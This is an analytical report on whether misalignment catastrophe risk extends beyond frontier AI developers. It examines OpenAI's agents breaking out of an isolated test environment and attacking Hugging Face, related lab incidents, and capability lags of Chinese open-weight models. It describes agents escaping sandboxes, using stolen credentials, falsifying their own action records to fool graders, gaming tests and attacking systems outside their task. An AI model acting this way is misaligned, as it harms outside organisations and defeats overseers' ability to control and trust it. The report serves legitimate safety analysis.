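# Whether the risk of a misalignment catastrophe is confined to frontier AI developers

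## What the claim says and what would decide it

A misalignment catastrophe is a disaster that an AI system causes while pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. Most of the worry concerns loss of control, in which a system acts outside anyone's effective control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and many arguments about catastrophe assume that loss of control can begin only with them. If that is true, supervising those companies covers nearly all of the danger, but if it is false, an unsupervised company or army could cause the same disaster some months later.

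### The terms

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error in its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), in a passage quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that errs through ignorance usually improves as its developer makes it more competent, but one whose actions consistently serve a goal its user does not share can get worse, because better planning helps it reach that goal.

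A frontier developer is one of the few organisations whose best model is at or near the highest capability in the world at a given time. A trailing developer, which may be a company or a state, builds or adapts capable models but is months or years behind. Its capability lag is how long it takes to match a capability after that capability appears at the frontier. A near-frontier model is no more than about a year behind the frontier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" more loosely, for any general-purpose system. Under that definition a trailing developer's model is also frontier AI, so the claim would no longer distinguish between the two kinds of developer.

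A trailing developer can build on other developers' models. Some firms publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Anyone with the hardware can run such an open-weight model or train it further into a derivative model. A developer without the weights can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Center for AI Safety, in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, counts Chinese companies' distillation of American models among the most contentious AI issues between the two countries.

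How much safety comes with the capability is less certain. Safety training is the part of training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Safeguards include those trained refusals and other measures that limit misuse of a deployed model, such as filters that run outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that with open weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall it. Interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, matters because a misaligned model may give answers that look fine, and a developer who cannot examine those computations can judge the model only by its answers.

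An unauthorised action is an act by an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that falls outside the scope its operators set, whether or not it causes harm. Such acts can fall well short of loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale that starts at 0, normal operation. Isolated incidents in live products are level 2, widespread incidents with measurable harm are level 4, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

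Some definitions of loss of control are stricter than others. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) applies the term wherever humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A claim about catastrophe needs the stricter definition, because an agent that escapes its restrictions for a weekend might meet the Panel's.

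### The frontier-only argument

The argument has three premises. Only the most capable systems could escape control and cause a catastrophe. The leading developer builds those systems first, so it faces the danger first. By the time other developers build such systems, safety methods have spread and the world has built defences. The conclusion is that any catastrophe would start at the frontier.

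The premise about capability has good support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to cause a catastrophe a system would have to combine several abilities: hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans in the real world and defeating other people's attempts to regain control. A weak system is likely to fail in at least one of these. Misalignment may also grow with capability, since early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that training rewards by mistake.

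*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains the order in which developers gain new capabilities. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of performance. The biggest spender can also reach a higher level than before, so it tends to find each new capability first. This gives everybody else a warning and some time. Pilz and his co-authors conclude that governments should use that time to prepare for wide access to dangerous capabilities, but they don't assume that governments will.

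People seldom defend all three premises in one place, and the view is easier to find in what they choose to study and regulate. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023 said that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites that sentence in setting its own scope. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* attributes the present danger to agents from leading companies and to the race those companies say they are in. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI to be improved more slowly, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call.

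None of this implies that Bengio or Amodei thinks trailing developers are harmless. Amodei's plan includes coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic also holds that any slowdown must preserve America's lead over China. That condition makes little sense unless China's AI development matters even while it trails, although the concern may be as much about power as misalignment.

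### The absolute-threshold reply

Whether a model can escape control depends on its abilities, not on whether it is the most capable model in the world, and later developers can reach the same abilities. A model that was dangerous when it led the world does not become harmless because four others have overtaken it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever made it.

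The reply also gains support from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that allows the harm. The leader is first in capability by definition, but not necessarily in the other two. The environment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what permissions it holds, and a government in a hurry may give an AI broad access and permissions in critical systems. Competition also gives deployers a reason to spend less on safeguards when they are slow or costly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues single out resource-constrained environments as having elevated risk.

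A defender of the frontier-only argument can answer that the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous rises over time. A rogue system must, among other things, beat the people and other AI systems that try to stop it, and these opponents improve. An ability that would have been enough for escape one year might not be enough two years later. This seems right as far as it goes, and the dispute then depends on whether trailing developers advance faster than improving defences raise the dangerous level.

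Lawmakers have tended to focus on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations). California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it reserves several duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Officials can check compute and revenue fairly easily, and both measures identify the leading firms. A fixed compute threshold also covers later developers that use as much compute as the leader once did. It can miss a developer that reaches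 the same ability through distillation or better algorithms, although the European Commission has the power to designate such a model under the EU law anyway. A revenue threshold exempts a small company from the extra duties however dangerous its model is, and neither law applies to foreign militaries.

### A formula for the disagreement

Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the chance that the leader's system escapes control with catastrophic capability. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the same chance for trailing developer *i*, and let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the share of that developer's risk left after defences, so that 1 means the defences do nothing and 0 means they always work. With *n* trailing developers, the total risk is

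$$R = 1 - (1 - p_L)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i d_i)$$

Each bracket is the chance that one developer causes no catastrophe, and the product of the brackets is the chance that nobody does. The frontier-only argument amounts to the claim that *p*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub> is close to zero for every trailing developer, either because its system is too weak or because defences would stop it. A longer capability lag reduces the risk mostly by lowering *d*, since defenders have more time, while poor safety practice raises *p*.

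The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula. The leader's risk is 5% throughout, and there are four trailing developers.

| *p* for each trailing developer | *d* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 10.6% |
| 15% | 0.05 | 7.8% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 21.0% |

The 10.6% figure assumes that each of the four trailing developers has a risk of 5% × 0.3 = 1.5%, which makes the total 1 − 0.95 × 0.985<sup>4</sup>. When defences remove 95% of the trailing developers' risk, the leader accounts for most of the total even if the others are three times as careless. When defences remove only 70%, the total is about twice the leader's own 5% if the trailing developers are equally careful, and about four times if they are three times as careless. In that last case, even if the leader were perfectly safe (*p*<sub>L</sub> = 0), the risk would still be 16.8%.

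If the risks are small and every trailing developer has the same chance *p*<sub>T</sub>, the trailing group adds about as much risk as the leader when *n* × (*p*<sub>T</sub>/*p*<sub>L</sub>) × *d* equals 1. For four trailing developers who are as careful as the leader, this happens when *d* is about 0.25. If *p*<sub>T</sub> is three times *p*<sub>L</sub>, it happens when *d* is about 0.08, so defences would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the trailing risk just to bring the group's risk down to the leader's. The trailing developers can therefore account for most of the risk together even if the leader is more dangerous than any one of them.

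Multiplying the brackets treats the developers' risks as independent, and they probably are not. Developers copy one another's methods, and a derivative model starts from somebody else's weights, so several systems could share a hidden flaw. If each developer's chance of failure stays fixed, a shared flaw makes failures more likely to occur together, which lowers the chance of at least one. In the 10.6% example, the total could fall as low as 5% if the trailing systems failed only when the leader's did.

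The formula is exact if each developer's figure is its chance of causing a catastrophe *given that no earlier developer has caused one*. The leader's success in avoiding a catastrophe is then evidence about the followers' risk. If the leader avoided one because its safety methods work and others can copy them, the followers' chances of causing one should drop. If it avoided one through luck, or through expertise that only its own staff have, those chances should hardly change.

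### Whether any system could yet do it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control in the strict sense. Its evidence predates December 2025. At that time, agents lost track of longer tasks, often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, and could not reliably copy themselves to new hardware because they had trouble with steps such as the identity checks that cloud computing providers require. Laboratory tests had produced simple versions of several relevant abilities, including one case in which a model copied what appeared to be its own weights to a new server. No test had produced anything close to the full combination.

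The same assessment gives reasons not to rely on it for long. The length of tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. Experts disagree about how far systems will advance, and some think they will never acquire the necessary abilities. If those experts are right, *p* is zero for the leader and for everyone behind it.

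The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later examined the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel's thematic brief gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. It says the end of this episode does not prove that humans will keep control of more capable agents. It adds that a failure at one company can spread to other companies and countries, and that no single company or government sees enough incidents to spot all the patterns alone.

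## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The best evidence that the danger lies at the frontier comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a detailed account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

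### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking work. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

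The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of similar scale. The split alone doesn't show which model was more inclined to attack, since it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

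### From a message board to a break-in

The first signs came two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in an internal service that agents use to download software, asking other agents for the file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time.

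On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how much the agents' messages mattered.

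By 8 July agents had found another way to reach the internet. That evening an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. They divided up work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks, on the grounds that the group would learn something.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them. The next day agents used stolen access together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories and some private data. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least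 four hours before the attack. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

The agents didn't need to attack anyone to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

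Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the imaginary grader, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. In both accounts of the attack, the agents wanted a passing score, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them trying to find the solutions. The two motives overlapped. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave the scorer as a reason and 89 gave solutions or other agents' records. The exact numbers deserve little weight because an AI model sorted the reasons and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

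Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But the agents often recognised that what they were doing was outside their task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to join. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

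The agents' deception mostly targeted the automated grader. They developed a way to falsify the record of their own actions and ran small trials of it in at least 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only weak, rare signs of agents trying to hide from people, but could not rule out cases their search had missed.

The agents' aim was narrow, and some way from a bid to escape human control. People close to the incident disagree about what it implies. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called it "a major warning shot" and suggested it might be the last. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still considers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The incident cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows that a group of agents can do serious unauthorised damage for something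 as petty as a test score.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

On 19 July an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure. Staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files those agents had left. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that it had already cancelled some in response to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered its role.

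OpenAI then locked away the research model and stopped training it and the models derived from it. It also restricted internet access across its research systems and isolated risky code more strongly. Automated monitors now read agents' written reasoning during the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false and are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI claims this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

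OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its models have in ChatGPT, to measure the effect of the safeguards that had been missing. It found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but if its result is even roughly right, the same model can behave fairly well or dangerously depending on the instructions and software around it. This matters for trailing developers because they may build an equally capable model long before they have equally effective safeguards.

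### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar behaviour by their own agents in 2026. Anthropic did so on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, also saw unauthorised actions when it carried out 122 test runs with access to the live internet in July. It found 19 such actions across 10 of the runs, so about 8% of runs contained at least one. Because this figure also counts runs without unauthorised actions, it is a better guide to how often such actions happen than a list of incidents.

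More cases at OpenAI emerged in the autumn. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI said the agents saw only public information. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, used data on the open web to find a more serious case, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI attempted a crude hack of an Education Department website and failed.

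On 16 November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He uses the phrase much more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. According to Inc. Russia, most of the incidents in the suit were not previously public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and says every large AI developer faces such risks.

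### Whether stronger models do this more

In the most direct comparison, AISI put OpenAI's models in a simulated environment and recorded how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target will later install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September, completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web describes the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested Astra before its release and with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

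The newer model completed the attack more than four times as often, which is good evidence that the danger rises with capability. It is weaker evidence that the inclination to attack rises too, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Sol may have tried nearly as often but failed more. Comparing two models from one company also can't separate the effect of capability from that of other changes in training. Neither model had its usual filters, so the percentages don't apply to the versions customers use.

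For a trailing developer, the 6.3% may matter more than the 29.2%. A model that matched Sol in skill and behaviour would complete about three such attacks in every 50 runs under these conditions, no matter how far ahead the leading developer was.

The other likely cause is training, where developers at any level can make the same mistakes. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings as training went on, because training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined the scoring of the July test. They found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so cheating carried no extra penalty. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports their argument and an experiment in which Anthropic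 repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. Afterwards the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers.

Developers behind the frontier can also train models on flawed rewards. A developer that trains agents on thousands of automatically graded tasks will probably write some bad ones, and a developer with fewer staff to check them may write more. However, a weaker model that learns bad habits from such tasks might lack the skill to break into another company.

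### Who would notice

One way to read this record is that these events happened at frontier developers because only their models could do such things. The Hugging Face attack looks like the work of very capable systems. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws and kept up a complicated project for days. The attack also needed many agents. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. A trailing developer with less computing power would launch fewer agents and might never get a group that size.

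The second reading is that we know about frontier developers' incidents because those developers monitor their agents, let outsiders test them and publish what they find. If two companies each had 50 incidents in a year, and one detected and published 40% of its incidents and the other 2%, the public would hear of 20 from the first company and one from the second. Counts of published incidents therefore can't show whether frontier developers have more incidents than other companies.

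OpenAI's own history supports this second reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI had monitoring tools and a response team, but it connected its agents to the break-in only through a coincidence involving cancelled credentials, after the break-in was already public. The government websites are further evidence. Transluce told Huamani and Burke that it had found more rogue activity aimed at federal and state sites, "some of which is not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Those agents could belong to OpenAI, another frontier developer, a trailing developer or someone running an open-weight model.

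Outside investigators get only partial information, even from a company that invites them in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the time frame their questions could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions. Their task did not include examining whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's case for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

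One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, required by law if companies won't grant it. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups, including METR and Transluce, deeper access to its models and systems. According to Inc. Russia, another of the four, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance. An army or a secretive company might never offer even such limited access.

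The second reading also has a weakness, because victims can notice an attack whoever launches it, as Hugging Face did without OpenAI's help. If trailing developers' agents were regularly breaking into large, well-defended companies, some of those companies would probably have reported the break-ins. But they might not know who was responsible, and could easily mistake a stray AI agent for a criminal gang. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, yet the two companies confirmed the connection only when they compared their findings.

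No attacks on this scale by trailing developers' agents are known, which is some evidence that such attacks are rare. It is much weaker evidence about smaller incidents, especially those that stay within a developer's own network. At least one smaller incident is known, because researchers training ROME, a small Alibaba model, noticed unauthorised actions and published them. Running the same tests on leading and trailing models would give a fairer comparison, because the result wouldn't depend on who chose to report incidents.

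OpenAI announced at the end of September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Financiarul reports that it cited security problems. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A developer that had not run internal safety tests would have had no reason to hold the model back.

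Cancelling a release deals with only part of the risk, however. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face did so during a safety evaluation, and OpenAI never planned to release it. A trailing developer that wanted to copy OpenAI's caution would need good tests and a secure place to run them, and OpenAI itself had no such place in July.

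## How far behind the frontier GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are

The public could already use one of the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in, so it matters how soon other developers can build something similar. The best measurements are of three Chinese open-weight models from 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, promising to publish its weights later that month. By most estimates, the leading Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones.

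### Putting models on one scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the American government. To combine results from many tests, it borrows item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model *i* gets an ability score θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* gets a difficulty score δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model completes the task is

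$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the scores that best fit all the results at once. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

CAISI then scales the scores so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 completes 90% of the time, it would succeed about 39% of the time.

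CAISI expresses a gap in months by finding an earlier American model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases. This is easy to understand, but it relies on a single number for each model. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long software projects gets a score somewhere in between, so the lag in months also averages its strengths and weaknesses.

### GLM-5.2 on public and private tests

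CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the lag is about six months. On a separate scale for hacking ability, GLM-5.2 is similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

Results on individual tests vary far more than those two figures suggest. The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent. Anthropic released the Mythos Preview model in April 2026, to selected partners only.

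| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
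| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All four models score close to full marks in mathematics and science, so those tests can hardly show a gap between them. The gap is clearer on the two software tests, where GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so developers can train their models towards it. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it.

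Training towards public tests probably explains part of the difference. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard across the industry, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks where they trail. But American companies do this too, and PortBench may also require skills that SWE-Bench Verified doesn't. One private test can't show how much each explanation contributes, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench to judge whether it measures programming fairly.

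Developers' own figures seem to overstate how close their models are to the frontier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6, which got 60%.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's published results also made V4 Pro look more capable than CAISI's tests did. They put it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time, while CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a non-public set of abstract puzzles on which it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

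Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, showed the same pattern. When CAISI tested it in November 2025, it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%. But it did worse than GPT-5 and the even older Claude Opus 4 on multi-step agentic hacking and software tasks, which require the abilities that mattered at Hugging Face.

On Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In a joint British and American test of its hacking ability, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. CAISI had earlier given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so repeated measurements can differ by a few points.

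The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

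A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks can be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on 20 on average.

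### Why the estimates differ

The UK's AI Security Institute has also measured the gap on its own tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index and found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on it between January and May 2026. An older Epoch AI analysis, covering Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025, found an average lag of seven months. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

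| Source | Model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | just under 7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Overall | 4 (average) |
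| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Overall | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Some of this variation is real, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is a weaker model than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2 is better at short hacking tasks than at long attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even when new. UK AISI treats its tests of long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The distinction hardly matters for loss of control, since a system would need both hacking skill and the ability to keep track of a long plan.

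Much of the rest of the difference comes from how people count the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch gave it 151.6 points, above GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months behind if you count from GPT-5's release. Epoch's figure of five months is also correct, because Epoch counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the trailing model, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

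Epoch also uses a lenient standard for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. It recalculates its index many times with resampled test results and counts the model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six. The average gap in early 2026, measured in index points, was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch says it may be underestimating the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

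Six to eight months is therefore a better estimate of the general lag in mid-2026 than four. For hacking, four to seven months fits the evidence. Both estimates compare only models that outsiders could test. They exclude OpenAI's unreleased research model, for instance, so the leaders may be further ahead than these figures suggest. Chinese companies may also hold back their best work, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that they have begun to do so.

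### What a lag of eight months means

If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *D* months, a developer *L* months behind has models that can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

With a doubling time of four months and a lag of eight months, the leader's model can complete tasks 2<sup>2</sup>, or four, times as long as the trailing developer's model can. When the leader's model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, the trailing developer's model can complete tasks that take about four hours. The table also shows the slower doubling time of seven months, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave as the trend since 2019.

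| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 4.0 times | 2.2 times |

A factor of four may be a comfortable lead for a company selling software, but if 16 hours were the dangerous level, the trailing developer would still reach it eight months after the leader. Faster progress would increase the factor without lengthening the delay. The calculation assumes that a developer has the same lag on long tasks as on benchmarks in general, but UK AISI's results on its simulated networks suggest that the lag on long tasks may be greater.

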